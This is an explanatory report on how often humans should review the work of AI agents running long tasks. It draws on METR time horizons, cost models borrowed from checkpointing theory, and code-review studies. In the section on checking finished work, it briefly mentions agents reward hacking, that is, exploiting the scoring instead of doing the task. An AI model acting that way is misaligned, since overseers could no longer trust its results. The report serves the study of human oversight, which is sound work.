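# Milestone and checkpoint reviews of long AI agent tasks

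## Milestone reviews and the cost of checking long agent tasks

A milestone review is a human examination of work in progress, held at a planned point before the task ends. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a command line, with little or no human input between steps. Agents can now work for hours or days on one task. An expert who wanted to read everything the agent produced, including the commands and the abandoned attempts, might need more time than the task's owner can pay for. To reduce the reading, the owner can divide the task into stages and have the expert review only what the agent hands over at the end of each.

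A deliverable is a piece of work that the agent hands over and that a person can examine on its own, such as a plan, a design, a code change or a draft. A checkpoint is a point at which an agent pauses or saves its state so that someone can review, correct or resume the work. Many checkpoints involve no human, since an agent may save its state every few minutes just in case it crashes. A gate is a milestone review that ends in a decision to continue, revise, hold or stop, and its exit criteria are the conditions a deliverable must meet to pass. A milestone review is not a gate if the reviewer only leaves comments while the agent keeps working.

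Milestone reviews are decades older than AI agents. Large engineering and defense projects came to run in phases, with a review before each new phase was funded, and manufacturers built similar "stage-gate" systems for new products. Software teams added inspections, in which colleagues read a design or code line by line before anyone built on it. An AI agent, however, can produce more in an afternoon than a reviewer can read in that time.

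### How long the tasks are

The best-known measure of the tasks agents can handle is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, the agent's predicted chance of success is

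$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a - b \ln t)}}$$

where the fit supplies $a$ and $b$ for each agent. The chance equals one half where $a = b \ln t$, so the 50% time horizon is $e^{a/b}$. The 80% horizon is shorter.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer can therefore infer little from task length alone about whether a particular piece of work is right.

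The horizon measures task difficulty, though people also misread it as the time an agent can run unattended. Agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than humans do. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. It reserves "long" for work such as debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes problems that only someone who knows the earlier work can understand. That dependence also makes long tasks awkward to review in pieces.

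Measured horizons have risen fast. Cotra (2026) recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest at the start of the year was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, measured at about 12 hours. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20, 2026, and includes results on much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

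The trend is more certain than any single horizon estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its older set of tasks. Cotra notes that this set has few long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. In the November set, most of the human times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation on the older data, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as one person differs from another, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026),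 in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Ordinary work is harder for agents than METR's benchmark. METR's tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and the people it timed on them are more like new hires than people who know the project. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole than under automatic scoring. OpenAI's reports are consistent with this. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents carrying out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few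 days. The November instalment (2026) gave less favourable details. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported from it that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference (the software that runs a trained model).

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times longer than those OpenAI sees internally and 41 times longer than those Google sees. Naam got the extrapolated horizons by converting scores on a different capability index, so I trust the direction of the gap more than its size.

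Agents are weakest on tasks for which nobody can write an automatic test. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research institute Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. Someone therefore still has to review the work, and it is difficult to decide how much of it to review.

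### A billing service in ten stages

In a hypothetical example, a software company asks an agent to build a service that bills each customer monthly for what they used. The agent runs for 200 hours, in ten 20-hour stages.

| Stage | Deliverable |
|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | A document stating what the service must do |
| 2. Architecture | A design showing the components and how they connect |
| 3. Data model | The structure of the database |
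| 4. Metering | Code that records each customer's usage |
| 5. Pricing | Code that turns usage into charges |
| 6. Invoicing | Code that assembles charges into monthly invoices |
| 7. Payments | Code that collects money and issues refunds |
| 8. Migration | Scripts that move existing customers across |
| 9. System testing | Tests of the whole service, with a report |
| 10. Deployment | The live service and a plan for reversing the launch |

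The 200 hours are the agent's running time. If the agent works three times as fast as a person, the job would take a person 600 hours, or fifteen working weeks, which is far longer than the one-week tasks in METR's latest results. Errors also accumulate. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each stage right, independently of the others, it has only about a 35% chance of getting all ten stages right.

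### Three ways to check the work

The company could wait and review only the finished service. This takes one review, which requires very little effort if a program can determine whether the result is correct. But a misunderstanding from stage 1 would surface only after the agent had built on it for another 180 hours, and much of that work would have to be redone. A good final score can also be misleading, because the agent may have reward hacked, meaning it exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. METR's evaluations involve about a thousand runs per model. METR searches these for reward hacks, and several people check the runs it flags.

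Alternatively, an engineer could watch every step. Only this method lets a person stop a harmful action in the middle of a stage, such as a command that deletes customer records. Watching in real time takes at least 200 expert-hours, and a task twice as long takes twice as many. Keeping up would also be hard, because many agents write code much faster than people do. OpenAI says its researchers often run several agent sessions at once, and Udinmwen reports that some run up $23,000 a day in computing costs for coding agents. Nobody reads all the output from that much work. Even a patient engineer can miss that the agent is building the wrong product, because each step may look sensible on its own.

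The remaining option is to review the deliverables at milestones. At the end of stage 1, the reviewer gets a twelve-page document with sixty numbered requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. Under requirement 23, a customer who changes plan during the month pays for each plan in proportion to the days used. The reviewer, who works in finance, knows that the company's contracts let customers who downgrade keep the old plan until the month ends. The agent couldn't have found this because nobody had written it down where it could look. The reviewer sends the document back after two hours, and the fix is one sentence. If the mistake had lasted until stage 9, fixing it would have meant revisiting the pricing code, the invoicing code and their tests.

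At the end of stage 6, a different reviewer gets a code change of 3,000 lines, a report of 140 passing tests, five sample invoices and a one-page summary. The exit criteria require every test to pass and the samples to match finance's own calculations to the cent. The reviewer recalculates two invoices by hand, closely reads the code for rounding and tax, skims the rest and approves the stage. The reviewer doesn't read the 20 hours of commands behind it or the metering code, which passed its own review 40 agent-hours earlier. The metering code timestamps usage in Greenwich time, while the invoicing code closes each month at midnight in the customer's time zone, so some usage from the last evening of the month will land on the wrong invoice. None of the samples includes such usage. This is an integration error, which results from how parts fit together and may be invisible in each part alone.

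Ten reviews of about two hours each would take 20 expert-hours, a tenth of the time needed to watch everything. "Expert-hours" here means the total skilled human time spent reviewing one task.

### Two claims to test

The economic claim for milestone reviews is that they make expert-hours per task grow sublinearly, so that doubling the length of a task less than doubles the review time. If the billing service needs 20 expert-hours and a system twice its length needs 30, the growth is sublinear. If the larger system needs 40, review time still grows in proportion to task length, even though milestones have reduced it. Sublinear growth may be achievable because a ten-page design takes about as long to read whether the agent spent 20 hours on it or 40. But it isn't guaranteed, because a company that keeps the same review interval (the amount of agent work between two reviews) will hold twice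 as many reviews on a task twice as long. The result therefore depends on the number and spacing of reviews.

The objection to milestone reviews is that they let errors through from one stage to the next. An escaped error is one that was present at a review but went unnoticed. The time-zone mismatch escaped at stage 6 even though the reviewer did everything the exit criteria required. Approval can make escaped errors harder to catch if later reviewers treat earlier stages as settled and stop checking them.

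Both claims could easily be true at once. The company could cut its expert-hours from 20 to 10 by holding five reviews instead of ten, but each deliverable would then represent 40 hours of unread work instead of 20. The timesheet would show the reduction in hours, while any additional errors might not surface until customers disputed their invoices. A figure for expert-hours therefore means little without a count of the errors that the reviews missed.

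## How review cost depends on the number and spacing of reviews

Frequent reviews use up expert time, while infrequent ones let the agent build on its mistakes for longer. A simple cost model with invented prices illustrates how to balance the two. It is not a published finding about agents.

Suppose that each review costs $c$, however much work it covers. The agent makes serious errors at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour of running time, and an hour of wasted agent work costs $w$. The review interval is $\tau$ hours. An error is equally likely at any moment between two reviews, so the agent works on top of it for $\tau/2$ hours on average before a reviewer finds it. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* gives the same half-interval for faults in machines that someone inspects periodically. The total cost per agent-hour is then

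$$C(\tau) = \frac{c}{\tau} + \frac{\lambda w \tau}{2}$$

A longer interval lowers the cost of reviews and raises the cost of wasted work. The total is lowest where the slope, $-c/\tau^2 + \lambda w/2$, equals zero:

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda w}}$$

For the billing service, suppose a review costs $100 (one expert-hour), the agent makes 0.05 serious errors per hour (one every 20 hours), and an hour of wasted work costs $10. The best interval is 20 hours, or ten reviews in 200 hours. The company spends $1,000 on reviews and loses $1,000 to wasted work. These two amounts are always equal at the best interval.

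Nobody knows $\lambda$ precisely, but the interval depends on its square root, so errors in the estimate have a smaller effect on the interval. An estimate four times too high halves the interval, which raises the total cost only 25% above the minimum. An interval twice too long raises it by the same amount.

The cost of a review includes more than the time spent reviewing. In Jones and Nichols (2021), *The CESAW dataset*, Nichols, who coached software teams, estimates that a one-hour staff meeting also takes 15 to 30 minutes of preparation and another 15 to 30 minutes to get back to work. If the agent also waits a day for a reviewer each time, ten reviews add ten days to a job that would otherwise take a little over eight. An owner who cares about the delivery date should include that delay in $c$, which lengthens the best interval between reviews.

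### The same formula in computing

Researchers and practitioners have used this square root for fifty years to decide how often a long computation should save its state, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the best time between saves as $\sqrt{2 T_s T_f}$, where $T_s$ is the time a save takes and $T_f$ is the average time between failures. At one IBM installation, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the best interval was about 21 minutes.

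The formulas match because a crash and an agent's error each lose half an interval of work on average. A crash destroys the work done since the last save, and an agent's error spoils the work done between the error and the next review. Young assumed that the operator notices a failure at once, which is not true of an agent's mistakes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) examined computing errors detected only after a delay, and found that Young's formula still holds as a first approximation if the delay is short compared with the time between errors.

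The approximation works only when the interval is much shorter than the average time between failures. In *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, Daly (2006) tested it by simulating a 500-hour computation in which each save took five minutes. The approximation worked well when failures came 24 hours apart on average, was beginning to break down at six hours, and failed entirely at 15 minutes. The billing example doesn't meet the condition, because the interval and the average time between failures are both 20 hours.

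A stricter calculation assumes that everything the agent does after its first serious error in an interval has to be redone, and that the redone work can also contain errors. An interval of $\tau$ hours then yields $(1 - e^{-\lambda\tau})/\lambda$ usable hours on average, or 12.6 usable hours out of 20. To get 200 usable hours, the agent must run for about 316 hours and pass through about 16 reviews instead of ten. But the best interval drops only to about 17 hours, and switching to it saves less than 1%. The simple formula therefore still gives a good estimate of the best spacing, though it underestimates the total cost when errors are common.

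Daly's fuller model also showed that the time needed to restart the machine after a failure has no effect on the best interval. Similarly, if every error costs an extra $500 no matter when someone finds it, the total cost rises but the best spacing between reviews doesn't change, because only costs that grow with delay are a reason to review sooner.

### Whether late errors cost more to fix

A single review at the end would be cheapest if errors cost no more to fix late than early. Software engineers have long believed that late fixes cost far more, largely because of work by Barry Boehm of the defense contractor TRW. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, used data from TRW, IBM, GTE and Bell Labs to argue that the cost of a fix climbs steeply as a project advances. Late fixes require reworking and retesting a large amount of design, code, documentation and training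 material. Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, put the cost of finding and fixing a problem after delivery at "often 100 times" the cost during requirements and design, but closer to five times for small, noncritical systems. McConnell (2001), in *An Ounce of Prevention*, cites a range of 50 to 200 times for requirements defects that reach users, but that figure also comes from Boehm, writing with Philip Papaccio in 1988.

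In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined the claim that defects take longer to fix the later they are found. They traced nearly every citation of this effect to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related works, and found that the original data were no longer available. They then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged when they introduced and removed each defect and how long the removal took. The median requirements error took 13 minutes to resolve in a requirements review and 24 minutes in system testing. For coding errors, the medians were 10 minutes in code review and 13 in system testing. The only difference that passed their statistical tests was for planning errors, which took 8 minutes to resolve in requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

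These results are hard to reconcile with Boehm's curve, which rises up to a hundredfold on large projects even before delivery. But the projects in the study were mostly small, with a median length of about two months, and the data end before delivery. All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method with frequent reviews that the employer of two authors developed and promotes. The teams had removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so the data can't show what would have happened without those early reviews. The medians also don't reflect the slowest fixes. The slowest tenth of requirements errors took at least 42 minutes each to resolve in a requirements review, and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

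Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) did find a rise within a single safety-critical project whose team used the same process. Across about 7,000 defects, fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making a mistake and detecting it. An error found four phases later would take about twice as long to fix as one found a phase later. The post also points out that early detection takes effort of its own, since people who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try out working software.

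A rise of this kind would change the billing example only moderately. If the cost of an error grew with the square root of the delay, and still came to $200 after 20 hours, the best interval would lengthen from 20 hours to about 26. Boehm's hundredfold figure is a stronger argument for a careful review just before launch than for frequent reviews during a task, because after launch a pricing mistake leads to refunds and lost customers as well as extra agent-hours. The argument for frequent reviews is weak, particularly when an agent can redo the work cheaply.

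### Choosing between stages

The model spaces reviews evenly, but the stages of a real task differ in length and in how much later work depends on them. Manufacturers face the same problem when they decide where on a production line to inspect. Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding (2006) describe the tradeoff in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies*, which covers nearly 100 articles. Inspecting only finished products keeps inspection costs low, but scrapping a finished product is expensive. Earlier inspection costs more but reduces the cost of scrap and makes the cause of a defect easier to trace.

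Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the location and the intensity of inspection vary. They proved that the cheapest plan is an "extreme-point" solution, which broadly means inspecting thoroughly at some points and not at all at others. For the billing service, this would favour a close reading of the requirements and the data model over ten quick skims. This is only an analogy, because a factory can estimate an item's defect rate from past batches, while the agent writes the billing service once.

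A Bell Labs paper, *Optimal Test Point Selection for Sequential Manufacturing Processes*, shows how to find the cheapest set of test points when the cost of a test depends on where the last one was. Its method, dynamic programming, works for reviews as well. Let $V(j)$ be the lowest expected cost of reaching the end of stage $j$ with a review there, and let $V(0) = 0$. Then

$$V(j) = \min_{i<j} \left[ V(i) + c_{ij} + L_{ij} \right]$$

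where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of reviewing stages $i+1$ to $j$ together and $L_{ij}$ is the expected waste from errors made in those stages. The billing service has 512 possible review plans, assuming that the last stage always gets a review. A spreadsheet can find the cheapest by working forward one stage at a time. The hard part is estimating the waste, which should be high where many later stages rest on the work. A review after the data model would probably survive the calculation, while a review between pricing and invoicing might not.

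More than half of the inspection models that Mandroli and colleagues classify, including Lindsay and Bishop's, assume that inspectors never make mistakes. But Boehm and Basili report that human peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%.

The simple model can allow for this. If each review has a chance $q$ of catching any error still present, the error survives for $\tau(1/q - 1/2)$ hours on average, and the best interval becomes

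$$\tau^* = \sqrt{\frac{c}{\lambda w \left(1/q - 1/2\right)}}$$

At $q = 0.6$ the interval shrinks from 20 hours to about 13, or 15 reviews in 200 hours. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* solves a more general version, in which the tests also take time and the failure rate can follow any pattern. The simple version assumes each review has an independent 60% chance of finding an old error, which is optimistic when reviewers don't reopen approved work, as with the time-zone mismatch.

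### What happens when the task doubles

Now suppose the company commissions a system that will take the agent 400 hours to build. If errors arrive at the same rate, the best interval is still 20 hours and the task needs 20 reviews. If the error rate halves, the best interval rises to about 28 hours and the number of reviews falls to about 14. The number of reviews therefore grows more slowly than task length only if longer tasks have lower error rates.

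They might if better agents do the longer tasks. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in the time a human would need. The agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life, and $\lambda$ equals $\ln 2$ divided by that horizon. At 0.05 errors per agent-hour, the half-life is about 14 agent-hours. For an agent that works three times as fast as a person, that is about 42 hours of human work, close to the week-long tasks reported for the newest models. The match is rough because the calculation counts every serious error as a failed task, and METR's tasks are tidier than work on a billing service.

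In Ord's model, an agent with twice the horizon makes errors half as often. If a company waits for such an agent before doubling the length of its tasks, the number of reviews grows only with the square root of task length. The number grows faster if the company gives the longer tasks to its present agent.

Later studies suggested that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on, which would help even when the agent stays the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) describes analyses that fitted a Weibull curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$, to agents' chances of completing a task of length $t$. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and declines if $\kappa$ is lower. In one analysis, $\kappa$ was between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and Ord also concluded that the rate probably declines.

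Reviews should then be close together early in the task and further apart later. In the simple model, the best number of reviews per hour is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so the total number of reviews over a task of length $T$ grows as $T^{(1+\kappa)/2}$. With $\kappa$ between 0.6 and 0.9, a task that needed ten reviews would need 17 to 19 at double the length, slightly fewer than the 20 that linear growth would give.

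Even this saving may not be real. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that such curves mix up changes in the failure rate during a task with differences between tasks. If some tasks are harder, agents fail at those early, and the tasks still going after many hours are mostly the easy ones. The average failure rate would then fall over time even if it were constant within every task. A company planning a particular 400-hour task shouldn't count on errors becoming rarer towards the end.

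### The time spent reading

So far each review has taken one expert-hour, whatever the agent produced. Reviewers also have to read the work, and a longer task usually produces more of it. If a review takes $a$ hours regardless of length and reading takes $r$ hours per agent-hour, the total for a task of $T$ hours is

$$H = \frac{aT}{\tau} + rT$$

The two-hour reviews of the billing service fit this if one hour is fixed and the other is spent reading 20 hours of output, so that $r = 0.05$. Ten reviews then take 20 expert-hours, half of it reading. The company can halve the fixed part by reviewing half as often, but the reading still takes ten hours because the amount of material is the same. Reading also doesn't change the best interval, since it adds the same amount of expert time per agent-hour at any interval.

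Careful reading takes far longer than this. Nichols strongly recommends inspecting code at no more than 200 lines an hour, and no more than two hours at a time. At that rate, the 3,000-line invoicing change would take 15 hours over eight sessions, instead of about two hours. If each of the five coding stages, from metering to migration, produced as much code, a full inspection would take 75 hours of expert time however the company spaced its reviews.

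The total grows faster still if reviewers go back over earlier stages. They may need to do this to find errors like the time-zone mismatch, though checking only the interfaces between stages takes less work. Suppose a task has ten stages, with a review after each, and reviewers reread everything so far each time. They read stage 1 ten times, stage 2 nine times, and so on, for a total of 55 stage-readings. For $n$ stages the total is $n(n+1)/2$, so twenty stages need 210, nearly four times as many for a task twice as long.

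The table compares these cases, with one fixed expert-hour per review and one hour to read the output of a 20-hour stage.

| What each review involves | Expert-hours, 200-hour task | Expert-hours, 400-hour task | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hour only, same error rate | 10 | 20 | 2.0 times |
| Fixed hour only, error rate halves | 10 | 14 | 1.4 times |
| Fixed hour plus new work, same error rate | 20 | 40 | 2.0 times |
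| Fixed hour plus new work, error rate halves | 20 | 34 | 1.7 times |
| Fixed hour plus all work so far, same interval | 65 | 230 | 3.5 times |

A company that required reviewers to reread all the work at every review would spend less by holding fewer reviews. With reading also priced at $100 an hour, the cheapest number of reviews falls from ten to about four for the 200-hour task, and from twenty to about six for the 400-hour task. Even with fewer reviews, expert time more than doubles between the two tasks, from about 29 hours to 76.

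### When the growth is sublinear

If reviewers read a fixed share of the work, expert time eventually grows almost in proportion to agent-hours, even with fewer reviews per agent-hour. In the fourth row of the table, the work doubles again to 800 hours and the error rate halves again, which raises the total from 34 expert-hours to 60, or 1.8 times as much. The ratio moves closer to 2 with each doubling because reading makes up a growing share of the total.

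Expert review time can keep growing sublinearly only if the amount experts read grows more slowly than the work. Some deliverables, such as a short design document, allow this. An automatic test can also replace some of the reading if a person has checked that it tests the right thing. A company could also cap each report at an hour's reading or have people review only selected milestones. With a one-hour cap and a halved error rate, the 400-hour task would take 28 expert-hours, against 20 for the 200-hour task. However, each reviewer would be approving 28 hours of agent work based on a report no longer than the one that used to cover 20. The estimate depends on the model's assumption that reviewers would still catch just as many errors.

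Even if the error rate doesn't fall, the company can also reduce expert time by accepting more wasted agent work. Reviewing the 400-hour task ten times, 40 hours apart, instead of twenty times would save ten fixed expert-hours, worth $1,000, but would raise the cost of wasted agent work from $2,000 to $4,000. A company that is short of experts might accept the net cost of $1,000 to free those ten hours. The net cost falls as agent work gets cheaper, and at $5 per wasted hour instead of $10, the two plans would cost the same.

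## Reviewing work in small increments: evidence from software

Software teams have reviewed work at very different intervals. In the 1970s a group of programmers might spend days inspecting one component, while many programmers now ask a colleague to approve a few dozen lines at a time. Teams have kept good records of how long these reviews take, but much poorer records of how many errors they miss.

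### Formal inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a method used at IBM in which a program goes through a series of operations, such as design, coding and unit test (testing each part alone), each with its own exit criteria. Fagan argued that without such criteria, a checkpoint is too negotiable to control the work. A design was ready for inspection when each statement in it corresponded to three to ten code instructions, and code was ready when it first compiled cleanly. After the inspection, the programmers had to fix every known error before the work could pass.

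An inspection usually involved four people: a moderator, preferably from another project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. Each studied the material alone, and then they met for no more than two hours at a time. In a design inspection, the coder paraphrased the design aloud, covering every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. They recorded the errors but left solutions for later. Afterwards the moderator checked the fixes, and if more than 5% of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

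Inspections raised coding productivity by 23% on one component of an IBM operating system, even counting the time they took. The design inspection saved a net 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines of code and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, after unit test, took 20 hours more than it saved. The inspected code also had 38% fewer errors in later testing than code reviewed in informal "walk-throughs".

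At the insurer Aetna, two programmers wrote a program of 4,439 statements. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, against an estimate of 62. The inspections caught 82% of the errors found through the first six months of use. These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The estimate came from an estimating program rather than a second team, and the 82% excludes errors nobody noticed. Fagan also warned that the IBM results might not be representative.

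Inspections also took a lot of staff time. One inspection of systems software took 90 to 100 people-hours and, judging by Fagan's rates, covered roughly a thousand lines. Aetna's programmers worked several times faster, but even at their rates, four people would need a total of about 39 hours to prepare for and inspect the billing service's 3,000-line invoicing change. The service's reviewer approved it in about two hours. Large companies had trouble even scheduling the meetings. In the mid-1990s, a typical release of AT&T's 5ESS telephone switch could require about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more people.

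### Smaller changes and shorter waits

Most teams have since replaced the meeting with modern code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change online before it joins the main version of the code. *Convergent Software Peer Review Practices* (Rigby and Bird, 2013) compares about 340,000 such reviews, from AMD, three Microsoft products and two Google-led projects, with 88 formal inspections at the telecommunications company Lucent. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) draws on logs of 9 million reviewed changes at Google, interviews with 12 people and a survey of 44.

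| Setting | Median lines changed | Median time to finish a review |
|---|---|---|
| Lucent inspections, 1990s | 263 | 10 days |
| Chromium OS | 78 | 15.7 hours |
| Android | 44 | 20.8 hours |
| AMD | 44 | 17.5 hours |
| Google, internal | 24 | Under 4 hours |

These times include waiting as well as reading. The number of reviewers has also fallen. The projects that Rigby and Bird studied typically had two reviewers per change, and at Google fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one.

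Rigby and Bird argue that these practices are probably good because very different teams arrived at them independently. But teams also copy each other's tools and habits, and almost nobody counted the defects. At AMD, 87% of reviews had no recorded defects, although reviewers there did discuss and fix problems. Microsoft's review tool had no place to record defects. Rigby and Bird infer from the three or four comments on a typical review that modern review finds about as many defects as inspection, which found a median of three per session at Lucent. This inference is generous, since many comments are questions or remarks about style.

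### One change from submission to merge

Suppose the billing agent splits its invoicing work into 30 changes of 100 lines each. The first adds a function that rounds charges to the cent. The agent submits it as a pull request, which is a proposed change with a short description. A program builds the service with the change and runs the tests. If anything fails, the agent has to fix it before a person reviews the change.

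The reviewer sees the old and new lines side by side and asks how the function rounds refunds. It rounds them the wrong way, so the agent uploads a corrected version. The reviewer checks only what changed since the first version and approves it. The review tool then merges the change into the main version of the code. This review is a gate with a very small deliverable, and its exit criteria are passing tests and an approval. At Google, someone who owns that part of the code must also approve the change.

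The second change calculates tax and uses the rounding function. If the agent waited for each approval before starting the next change, 30 waits of four hours would add 120 hours to a stage that takes 20. To avoid this, programmers often submit a chain of dependent changes. The agent writes the tax code on top of the rounding code while the rounding code is still under review, and the reviewer approves the changes in order. But the agent is again building on unreviewed work. If the reviewer rejects the first change, the agent may have to revise the other 29.

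### Whether splitting a change helps the reviewer

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested the benefit of splitting in a controlled experiment. They asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 lines of changes to a small Java game. The changes gave one enemy new behaviour and reorganised code that all the enemies shared, and the researchers had planted three defects in them. Half of the participants received everything in one pull request, and the other half received a separate pull request for each job.

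| Result | One pull request | Two pull requests | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects found, whole group | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms, whole group | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements, whole group | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Splitting reduced false alarms but didn't help reviewers find more defects. Each group had 42 chances to find a planted defect (14 people and three defects) and missed more than half. In screen recordings, participants with two pull requests opened more of the related files before commenting, which may explain why they raised fewer false alarms.

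With only 14 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the data are consistent with reviewers finding anywhere from 0.8 fewer defects each, on average, to 0.4 more. The false-alarm result is also fragile, since it depends on seven comments and the researchers did not correct for running several tests.

The experiment also split up a short change that combined two unrelated jobs. It didn't compare one 3,000-line change with 30 small ones, which is closer to the choice an agent's owner faces. On that question, di Biase and colleagues cite work by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who found that reviewers performed significantly better on small changes than on long, complex ones. An owner therefore has good reason to make an agent break up a change too long to read carefully, but can expect little benefit from cutting a 100-line change in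 half.

### What splitting costs

Each extra change adds a hand-off, because the reviewer has to stop other work, open the change and recall what it is for. If each hand-off takes ten minutes, 30 of them take five expert-hours, more than twice the length of the original review. At Google's median of 24 lines per change, the invoicing work would become 125 changes, and the hand-offs would take about 21 hours. In the experiment, the group with two pull requests took longer to find a second defect, with a median of 375 seconds against 222. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers suspect that switching between pull requests slowed people down.

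Splitting the work can also make it harder for a reviewer to see the whole. A typical Google developer reviews about four changes a week, so 30 changes would take one person more than seven weeks at that pace. The company would probably divide them among several people, none of whom would see how a whole invoice is put together. Each could approve a sensible piece and still miss an error that appears only when the pieces are combined. To keep some of that overview, the company could have one person approve a short design first and then follow the whole chain of changes.

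Reviewers also come to know the code. Rigby and Bird counted the files each developer had changed or reviewed, and found that the median was 66% to 150% higher than when they counted only the files each had changed. When an agent writes the code, review may be the only way anyone on the team gets to know it.

### When AI writes most of the changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI, measured by pull requests merged per engineer per month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, and each active developer was submitting 2.1 times as many as in early 2025.

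The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

Multiplying the volume by these shares suggests that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times, while the total rose 3.1 times. Human attention therefore grew more slowly than the work, which is the economic result that milestone reviews are supposed to produce. But this happened largely because the company let people approve changes without comment or skip reviewing them, not because each review became more efficient.

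He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Among those a human reviewed, pull requests with the AI label took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to a merge and drew about 9% more human comments. They went through no more rounds of revision and were about as likely to be merged. The 20% is a difference in elapsed time, so it could reflect more careful reading or a longer queue.

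The queue got longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes that received written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit (a saved set of edits) to merge. That minimum peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

The researchers detected no sudden drop in quality from thinner review. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-labelled change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss hidden defects and code that works but becomes harder to maintain.

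The evidence on output is stronger than the evidence on review. He and colleagues estimated the gain in output by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of about 1.5 times, though two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain gains. Their evidence for a company-wide decline in human review is a trend at one company, with no comparison group. A shortage of reviewers could explain the decline, but managers also chose to adopt automatic approval and might have done so even with plenty of reviewers. The AI label wasn't assigned at random either, so labeled changes may differ in difficulty from the rest.

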